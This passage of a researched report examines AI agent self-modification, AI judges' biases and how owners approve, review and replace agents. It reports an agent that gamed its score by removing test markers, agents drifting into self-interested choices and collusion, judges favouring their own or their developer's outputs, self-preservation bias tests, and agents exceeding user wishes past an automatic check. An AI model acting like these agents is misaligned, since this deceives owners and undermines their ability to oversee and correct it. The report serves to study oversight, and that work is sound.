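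The two search agents did about equally well, but the researchers tested the resulting agents only on the benchmark used to select them. Agents with the same score can behave quite differently. Checking the six final agents for reward hacking, for example, could have shown whether the choice of search agent affected their behavior, though three runs with each search agent might have been too few to tell.

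In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each improved the code around themselves from the same minimal start, and they ended up with different, model-specific versions. The models may have had different preferences, but this result doesn't establish that. Each model had to work with the code it edited, so the differences may simply reflect what suited each one.

Other systems let software make some of the decisions that people made in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), software also approves the changes. One component proposes a new version of the code around a model. Before deployment, another component checks that the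 new version improves on the current one and still does what the current one did reliably, then accepts or rejects it. The owner of such a system could truthfully say that every version is reviewed before it goes into service, even though software does the reviewing.

### Changes in the middle of a run

All these searches include a step where a new version waits for a decision, even if no person makes it. Continual Harness, which Rana and Singh cite as a warning, largely removes that step. Its author, Seth Karten, traces it to a project in which Google's Gemini model played Pokémon games. In *Continual Harness*, posted under the name milkkarten (2026), he explains that a person edited the code around the model in the early games. By a later game, the model was editing that code itself, naming its own strategies and turning loopholes in the game into reusable routines.

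In the current system, a separate model call rereads the record of play and makes these edits during the run. In a follow-up also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that 62% of the system's actions across 25 games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came from saved skills. Most of the behavior an observer saw would therefore have come from routines that didn't exist when the run began. Karten says the next step is stronger checks on the evidence behind each revision.

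Owners can get this kind of learning without giving up control. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a form of it that records what prompted each edit and what the edit was meant to achieve, and that can return to earlier versions. Its revisions add to a base set of instructions but can't rewrite it, so a person can fix some traits in advance and leave the rest open.

### Drift through memory alone

An agent can change its behaviour without any change to its model or code. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave models mathematics problems that they could either work out directly or solve with a programming tool. The models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. In each of five rounds, the models attempted easy problems, and the researchers then tested them on hard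 ones. The models' prompts kept a record of their past choices and rewards on the easy problems.

| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards for tool use | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

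The model trained with rewards for using the tool ended up using it least. The drop in tool use is too large to be due to chance. The drops in accuracy are less certain, particularly for the untrained Qwen model, whose score fluctuated and fell by only 4.5 points overall.

The new behaviour, which Han and colleagues call self-interested, may have a more ordinary explanation in the payoffs. Using the tool lowers the score by an extra 0.5 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. A cost-conscious owner would want the models to skip the tool on easy problems, but they carried the habit over to hard problems, where it no longer made sense. An obedient customer-service agent could go wrong in the same way if it spent a month on simple questions and then received a complicated complaint.

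In another experiment, habits spread between agents. Eight copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough of them colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Abstainers kept what they had. All eight could see the others' past choices and the results.

When collusion needed only four participants to succeed, 76.8% of the untrained copies colluded at first. One method of training against collusion reduced this to 57.1%, and another reduced it to 35.7%. Over three rounds, however, collusion rose again wherever two or four participants were enough. Where six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding.

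The agents in these experiments changed because their memory changed, not because a search program selected among them or one agent replaced another. Approval before deployment is therefore a weak safeguard for any agent that keeps its history. Clearing the memory would presumably have restored the original behaviour, but also erased everything useful the agent had learned. The researchers designed the situations to reward the unwanted choice, so the results provide little evidence of how often real work would reward it.

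### Would an owner have stopped it?

The searches for better agents were much smaller than the firm's hypothetical search. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 an agent. At that price, testing 10,000 variants a night would cost $2.75 million. AIDE² adopted fewer than one change a day. A person could have read every adopted change in either experiment, so the pace of change wasn't the reason people were left out. Understanding the changes would have been harder than reading them, and the AIDE² paper acknowledges this difficulty with its own agents.

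It is less clear that an ordinary owner would have read them. The researchers who caught agent 114 were studying self-modification, knew that agents might game the score, and had designed the markers themselves. They lost nothing by rejecting the top scorer. A manager would have to turn down an apparently perfect agent in favour of one that scored 1.67, possibly while a rival was deploying something similar. But a manager whose agent invented its results would get complaints from customers whose orders never shipped.

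None of the experiments put a paying owner in this position. Researchers could test this directly by running the same search many times, letting an owner who bears the costs refuse agents in half of the runs, and comparing the agents that spread. Ten runs with a veto and ten without would cost about $440,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per run, not counting payment for the owners' time. A cheaper test could use the existing archives. Researchers could offer agents 96 and 114 to people who run software teams, show some of them only the scores and others the altered code as well, and count how many in each group choose agent 114.

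## Experiments on AI judges that choose between candidates

The Darwin Gödel Machine could score its agents by running tests on their code. The customer-service firm has no such test for a good conversation, so its software would probably use a language model to judge which of two agents handled a complaint better. The manager's criteria would then still determine which agents are copied only if the model made the same choices the manager would.

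### Measuring agreement with a person

An AI judge usually either reads two candidates and picks one, or reads them one at a time and gives each a score. Many judges favour whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second, so researchers often show each pair in both orders and average the results.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a person make the same choice, but this can flatter a useless judge. If the manager approves 95% of agents and a program approves 95% at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

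$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The random program gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 400 pieces of code by the company whose services the code used. They agreed on 373 (93.25%), and kappa was 0.91, which implies that they would have agreed on about 25% by chance.

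To compare scores, researchers often use rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the person put the candidates in the same order. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' scores for 40 transcripts with people's scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. These two probably had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.86 leaves some disagreement, and it doesn't show whether the judge differs from people at random or consistently in one direction.

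### Models that prefer their own text

An early worry was that a judge would favour itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. For each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time, they can't both be judging by quality alone.

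Panickssery and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. As they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models preferred it more strongly. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels saying who had written each summary. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, though the researchers don't regard the correlation as proof.

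The same models also had a more basic flaw as judges, because the order of the two summaries affected their choices. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model favours whichever identity it has been given. When the researchers convinced one model that it was another, it favoured that other model. The effect extended to evaluations of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. An owner who edits a line of a judge's instructions could therefore change which candidate it favours, perhaps unintentionally.

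### People and models choosing between descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked whether models favour AI-written text more than people do. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) write new ones. For each product, the models received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. The same five models then read both descriptions and recommended one item.

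Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made similar choices without knowing who had written what. They saw only text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Item and writer of the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
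| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

If models choose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and people choose them 36% of the time, then in at least 53% of comparisons a model picks AI text that a person would not have picked. For films described by GPT-3.5, models and people both chose the AI text 57% of the time, but they could have chosen it for different films.

Laurito and colleagues call the human side of the comparison preliminary. It used only thirteen assistants, who weren't spending their own money. That is probably enough people to show that the product gap exists, but not to measure it precisely or to represent any particular owner.

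In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's general appeal and each judge's habits, a difference that chance could easily explain. A five-point preference would very probably have shown up in the data. Instead, all five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI describes brands, but the data are public and the calculation is easy to repeat.

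A firm therefore can't rely on a judge from a different company to remove the bias. A panel of judges won't remove it either if they all score the same style higher.

On some other tasks, judges do favour their own family of models. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) is especially close to the firm's case because its four AI judges scored agents that handled customer complaints. After the researchers adjusted for how generously each judge scored, every judge still gave its largest advantage to agents built on its own family of models, though GPT-5 did so least. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen résumés. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, these models may favour résumés they wrote themselves, even over those written by competing AI systems. But Żatuchin's review includes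 a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which, on pairs of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured themselves and nine did the opposite.

### Choosing a supplier or a judge

Agents increasingly pick which outside services and models to use, often without anyone noticing. Catal and colleagues gave models programming tasks, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, that services from several companies could perform equally well. To control for each service's general popularity, they compared each model with three models whose developers sold none of those services.

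When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten with an affiliated company favoured that company's services by a statistically significant margin. The largest margin was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two models significantly favoured other companies' services. When the models worked as agents and built ten linked files, all seven that took part favoured their own company's services. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 71% of the time, 39 percentage points more than the comparison models did.

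Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90% of its choices in later, unrelated files were also Google services. Much of that may only reflect its general tendency to choose Google. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is stronger evidence of persistence because it rarely started with an Alibaba service, but when it did, it stayed with Alibaba about 78% of the time, though that figure comes from only nine runs. Catal and colleagues measured what the models chose, not why. A model might choose its developer's services more often just because its training data included more of their documentation.

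*The Quiet Bundling*, a post on the newsletter Free Systems, tested something closer to the firm's decision. It had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, appoint an AI judge for tasks such as settling contract disputes. When given no list of candidates, each nearly always appointed its own model. Yet neither was meaningfully more generous when grading code labeled as its own company's. Apparently, an agent that grades fairly can still favor its own model when choosing a judge.

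### Telling the judge to be fair

The researchers then told each agent that a rival's model had proved the most reliable judge. Codex generally followed the recommendation, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time. When the researchers ran the same Claude model directly, without the Claude Code software around it, the figure fell to 7%.

Most of the stubbornness therefore came from something other than the model alone. In a related test, where the agent chose which company's AI to call from a program, Claude's written reasoning cited an entry in the software's list of skills for working with Anthropic's products. The researchers suspect that something similar influences its choice of judges. Because the comparison removed the whole wrapper at once, it can't identify which part was responsible, but it does show that an owner can remove much of a bias by changing the configuration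 around the model.

Claude had some reason to disregard the evidence in the test about calling another company's AI. The researchers had invented the benchmark figures that favoured OpenAI, and Claude remarked that the figures seemed designed to push it that way. An obedient agent would presumably have followed a plain order to use a named rival, but then the owner would be making the choice. An owner who delegates the choice needs an instruction such as "choose the best one and don't favour anybody", and the evidence on whether such instructions work is discouraging.

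*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested agents that selected news articles. Telling them not to favour any source did little to change their preferences and sometimes strengthened them. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied the effect of empty praise, such as calling a weather service "world-class", in the descriptions agents use to choose tools. Heavy praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, and a warning in the agent's instructions helped only one of five models. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that rewording the instructions changed which of several equivalent tools a model favoured but did not make its choices even.

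Changing what the judge sees looks more promising than asking it to be fair. *Advertising to Agents* recommends listing each tool's abilities and limits in fixed fields, hiding sales language from the agent and shuffling the order. Listing the alternatives isn't enough on its own. In the experiments by Catal and colleagues, a list of suitable services cut the bias of Amazon's Nova Pro from 51 points to 11 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13 to 20.

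In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Żatuchin reviews, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it could think for longer, mainly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. This is useful for an owner because it returns the decision to someone else. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents favoured certain sources even when other items met the request equally well, and that training on preferences could create or reduce this favouritism.

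### Error, bias and better judgement

A judge that disagrees with the manager may be making random errors, applying a criterion the manager never chose, or judging better than the manager does. These three cases have very different effects on which agents the firm copies.

Random error weakens selection but doesn't change its direction. In the runs where Żatuchin could trace the order of the options, order alone decided a median of 40% of the items. Suppose a judge choosing between two agents would pick the manager's preferred agent 90% of the time if order had no effect, but order decides 40% of its choices. If the software shuffles the order, the judge picks the preferred agent 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. That is 24 points better than chance instead of 40, so the firm's agents still improve in the direction the manager wants, but more slowly.

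In tests by Laurito and colleagues, Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73% of the time. A judge with that preference would tend to favor the agent already in service if the software always listed it first.

Asking the judge again helps only with random error. Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times. GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, so averaging them would give a more reliable score. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, but they could still be biased.

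Researchers can test a judge for bias by holding the candidates' quality fixed and changing only details that shouldn't affect the choice. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, testers asked Claude models to pick the best AI model from a set of test scores, labelled with either real names or code names. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to choose itself when the real names were shown, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were less likely to. All four Claude models favoured poems labelled with their own name. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to decisions about replacement. A model sees the same performance data twice, first in the role of the system in service and then in the role of its proposed successor. If it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second, the data can't explain the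 change, because they are identical.

Testing whether a judge chooses well requires checking its choices against objective results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated cases where a judge was right to prefer its own answer from cases where that answer was objectively worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. But when these models answered wrongly, they favoured their wrong answers more strongly than weaker models favoured theirs. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful self-preference.

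The firm could check whether customers had to call back. If the manager wants problems solved, and the judge's choices lead to fewer repeat calls than the manager's, then the judge serves that aim better than the manager does. The firm has no such check for matters of taste, such as how warm a reply should sound. If the manager likes plain replies and the judge picks effusive ones, the judge is selecting for something other than what the manager wants. The product descriptions in *AI–AI bias* are closer to matters of taste, because both texts in a pair described the same product and a shopper gained nothing by choosing one over the other.

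### The same judge every night

Random errors partly cancel over many choices, but a bias pushes the same way every time. Suppose a search keeps a large pool of agents, a tenth of which write effusively, and the agents are otherwise equally good. To fill each place in the next generation, the judge compares two agents drawn at random, and the search copies the winner. The share of effusive agents then grows as follows:

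| How often the judge picks the effusive agent over a plain one | Generations until effusive agents grow from 10% to 90% of the pool |
|---|---|
| 50% | No steady growth |
| 52% | About 110 |
| 55% | About 44 |
| 89% | 6 |

If an AI judge prefers one kind of agent 89% of the time, the rate at which models chose GPT-4's product descriptions, that kind takes over the pool in less than a week of nightly generations. A 52% preference has the same result in under four months, though it would hardly matter to someone using the judge once. The calculation assumes that the judge's preference never changes and that nothing else favours the other agents. If the other agents solved more problems and the judge's choices reflected this, a 52% preference might not be enough for the preferred kind to ever take over.

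Small biases are also hard to detect. The firm would need about 4,900 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Software could run those overnight on pairs that differ only in effusiveness, but someone would first have to think of testing for it. To find a preference no one suspected, people would have to compare the agents themselves, and no manager is likely to make 4,900 comparisons.

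## Records of how owners review, approve and replace agents in use

Firms rarely publish how often managers refuse new agents. Anthropic has published a good deal about a related kind of approval, because its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve or refuse commands and file changes. These requests are called permission prompts.

### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes software that answers permission prompts in the user's place, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Approving a plan therefore supplies 0.7 bits of information, while approving a prompt supplies only 0.04 at the 97% acceptance rate.

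People who accept nearly every command can therefore be quite demanding about plans. Prompts to approve commands arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas a plan lays out a whole approach that the user can disagree with. Like a plan, the manager's morning offer comes rarely, but its summary of a top-scoring agent tells the manager much less about what the agent will do.

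Both attentive and inattentive owners can have a high approval rate, and an experiment by Anthropic helps to distinguish them. It resembles slipping a plainly bad agent into the manager's morning offers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

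The testers had no project of their own to lose, so programmers protecting a real database might do better. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic check works.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen which kind of approval to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

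### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. In the paper, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
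| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents. Beginners approve each action before it runs and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may come simply from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching that many.

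If owners supervised whole agents in the same way, they would let software deploy new versions freely, then withdraw the bad ones. That works when the faults are visible. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or to stop it when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Unlike a leaked address, these are problems a user can notice while the agent is working.

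Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A Claude model classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see reviews that customers do later in their own systems.

### From approving an action to changing the agent

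All these figures concern agents' actions, not the choice of which agent to copy. A programmer who stops an agent from deleting a folder hasn't rejected the agent and can use the same configuration again the next day. So the 97% figure doesn't show how often owners would approve a new agent.

Approving an action can still change an agent's configuration. Claude Code users can click "don't ask again", which saves a permission in their settings. By June 2026, 62% of users had done this for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or had used a mode that skips the prompts. A programmer who wants to avoid one interruption may therefore give every later session a permission without anyone considering whether those sessions should have it.

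Suppliers can change settings too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on several paid plans with automatic approval. Users who had already chosen a default could keep it, and others accepted the new setting if they did nothing. In other cases one customer decided for many people, as when Garner Health, a US company, made automatic approval the default for all 550 of its employees.

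The automatic check also comes with most of its criteria already written. According to Anthropic, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and compares each action with a fixed set of instructions. Users can edit what the check treats as trusted, what it blocks and what it exempts, but it starts with more than twenty blocking rules and works without any edits. An owner who keeps the defaults is letting software decide which actions to allow, using criteria that Anthropic wrote.

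In tests, the check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Usually the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" code might seem to cover deleting its history. Anthropic says the check is an improvement for people who skip the prompts and arguably a step backwards for people who read them carefully.

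### Letting software choose the model

A router is software that decides which of several models answers each request. RouteLLM, an open-source router from 2024, chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheap one. For each request q, it estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and uses that model only if

$$P(\text{strong model wins} \mid q) \geq \alpha$$

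The owner sets α, which determines how much they pay for quality, and the software chooses which model gets each request. RouteLLM learned its estimates from people's votes between pairs of answers, and some versions also used GPT-4's judgements. On one benchmark, it kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while sending GPT-4 about 14% of the requests.

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose a model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI continued to train it on signals such as when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. Users therefore helped decide which model responded, mostly without meaning to. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic routing for users on its free and cheapest plans and gave them the faster model by default. This shows that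 an owner can delegate millions of small choices and still take them back, if it notices that it dislikes the result.

Companies publish less about letting software tune and replace their agents. The closest example to the nightly search comes from Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Anthropic reports that research agents at Nuro work overnight to "hill-climb evaluation metrics", meaning they make repeated changes and keep those that raise a measured score. By morning, they hand over finished code for people to review.

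Nuro's timetable is the same as the hypothetical firm's, but its agents may be improving software other than agents. Its engineers also receive the code itself, which would have been enough to expose the removed markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Anthropic presents Nuro as a satisfied customer and doesn't report how many of the overnight changes Nuro's engineers reject.

Automatic approval of actions can also leave people with more finished work to review. At business customers that had adopted automatic approval, its users completed about 25% more code changes than others. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less attention.

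### AI's part in building its successors

AI model developers are owners too, and their choices affect everyone who builds agents on their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though no system can yet design and develop its own successor without help.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of how much AI assistance speeds up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the study between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks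 are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

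where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. Doubling the labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After allowing for extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI.

This disagreement matters for control as well as forecasting. People decide how much computing power to buy and which experiments get it. The more of the speed-up comes from computing power, the more of it a company could reverse through an ordinary budget decision, even if people no longer understood much of the research. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result favours regulation that restricts computing power for research.

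### Who signs off on a new model

People at Anthropic still decide whether to train and release a model. Under the safety policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer made the final judgement on whether a model was safe enough. In November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

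These decisions changed which models went into use and when, so owner approval did limit deployment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei as saying that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so giving up six weeks was a substantial competitive sacrifice.

It is less clear how well informed these decisions are. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model in February 2026, acknowledged that staff had used the model itself to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results, partly because time was short. It noted the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation. An obedient model wouldn't do so on purpose, but it could make a mistake that its own tests then fail to catch.

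The outside group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

A later disagreement was over whether Anthropic had met a threshold in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thought Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic first told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10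 November said that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models.

A careful outside review can be published after the developer's next model is released. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Between those dates, Anthropic released a system card for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which put the R&D speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

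### Release intervals and service lives

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released at least seven versions of Opus, its line of large models, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5. That is one every 2.7 months or less. Models stay in service for longer than this, because developers keep several on offer at once. These models have left the platforms that developers use to build agents:

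| Model | Release | Withdrawal | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 (a preview) | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |

Service lives seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend. It leaves out models still in use, and any 2025 model that has already been retired must have had a short service life.

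Withdrawing a model affects an owner's right to refuse a replacement, because it removes the fallback that Romer and Rosenthal's voters had. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. But customers can't run agents on a stored model that Anthropic no longer serves.

The instructions and software around a model change much faster than the model itself. Anthropic released version 2.1.0 of Claude Code in early January 2026, and outside testers were using version 2.1.205 by 17 July. If each version number was a release, Anthropic made slightly more than one release a day, or about 90 for every new Opus model. Developers can also reverse an update quickly, as OpenAI did with one to ChatGPT in April 2025.

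A chief executive makes a useful yardstick for these rates. The median chief executive of a large US company in the S&P 500 index had been in the job for about five years in 2022. (Full tenures are longer, since this counts people who haven't left yet.) At recent rates, five years would contain this many generations:

| What the owner replaces | Interval | Generations in five years |
|---|---|---|
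| The model, only when its supplier withdraws it | 12 to 24 months | 2.5 to 5 |
| The model, at every new Opus release | About 2.7 months | About 22 |
| The software around the model, at the pace of Claude Code | About a day | Up to about 2,000 |
| The hypothetical firm's agent | A night | About 1,800 |

A chief executive could seriously review each of 22 models, at about one a quarter. Nobody could do that for 2,000 changes to instructions and tools, although many of those will be trivial. Arguments about turnover therefore apply much more strongly to the code around a model than to the model itself. If AI continues to speed up research, models may also start to change faster, but at twice the present rate a chief executive would still have only about 45 to review in five years.

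### Lineage records and release thresholds

Some proposals would make it easier for people to keep deciding. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want for each configuration would also cover reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training. Rana and Singh also want release to depend on several conditions:

- The agent can't acquire cloud computing by itself or put itself into service unsupervised.
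- Each variant carries a digital signature, and its developer can revoke it.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, and an independent system logs its high-risk actions.
- The agent passes shutdown tests set in advance, which check that it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

The records are mainly relevant to whether an owner can undo a change. If this year's customer-service agent cuts conversations short, a record of its ancestors shows where that began and which other agents inherited it. If the records include reward models, an owner could also see who last changed the score and when, which helps in judging whether writing the score counts as selecting agents.

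The ban on unsupervised deployment still allows a manager to approve an agent each morning after reading only a summary. Rana and Singh call their conditions thresholds, but none sets a number, such as how many generations may pass between full reviews. The shutdown tests check whether an agent obeys, which doesn't show who chose it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require all leading developers to have such embedded evaluators. Parekh compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

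Evaluators who work inside a company may be able to see a trait that is spreading, because they can look at models before release and don't depend entirely on what the company publishes. They may also find a problem while the model is still in use, instead of months later.

People outside the company that owns a model see less of the evidence about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic, as the owner, still learns what the evaluators found, which is what matters for its own choice. But customers who build agents on the model are owners too, and they have to take much of the evidence on trust.

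Embedded evaluators can't reject a model, but under Amodei's plan, government or licensed testers could block both a release and further training inside a company.

### A wait before a model helps to build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Parekh reports that the wait starts when training ends, that the model can do safety and security work during it, and that Amodei describes it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

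The wait is meant to limit how many generations pass between reviews. If each model had to wait before helping with the next, and the rest of development took no time, five years could hold at most about 130 generations with a 14-day wait, 30 with a 60-day wait and 20 with a 90-day wait. At its recent rate, Anthropic would produce about 22. The 60-day and 90-day waits would therefore do little to slow today's releases, but they would prevent a large acceleration. The 14-day wait would still allow releases to become several times more frequent.

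A delay gives people time to review a model, but they have to use that time well. During its six-week delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own models found many of them.

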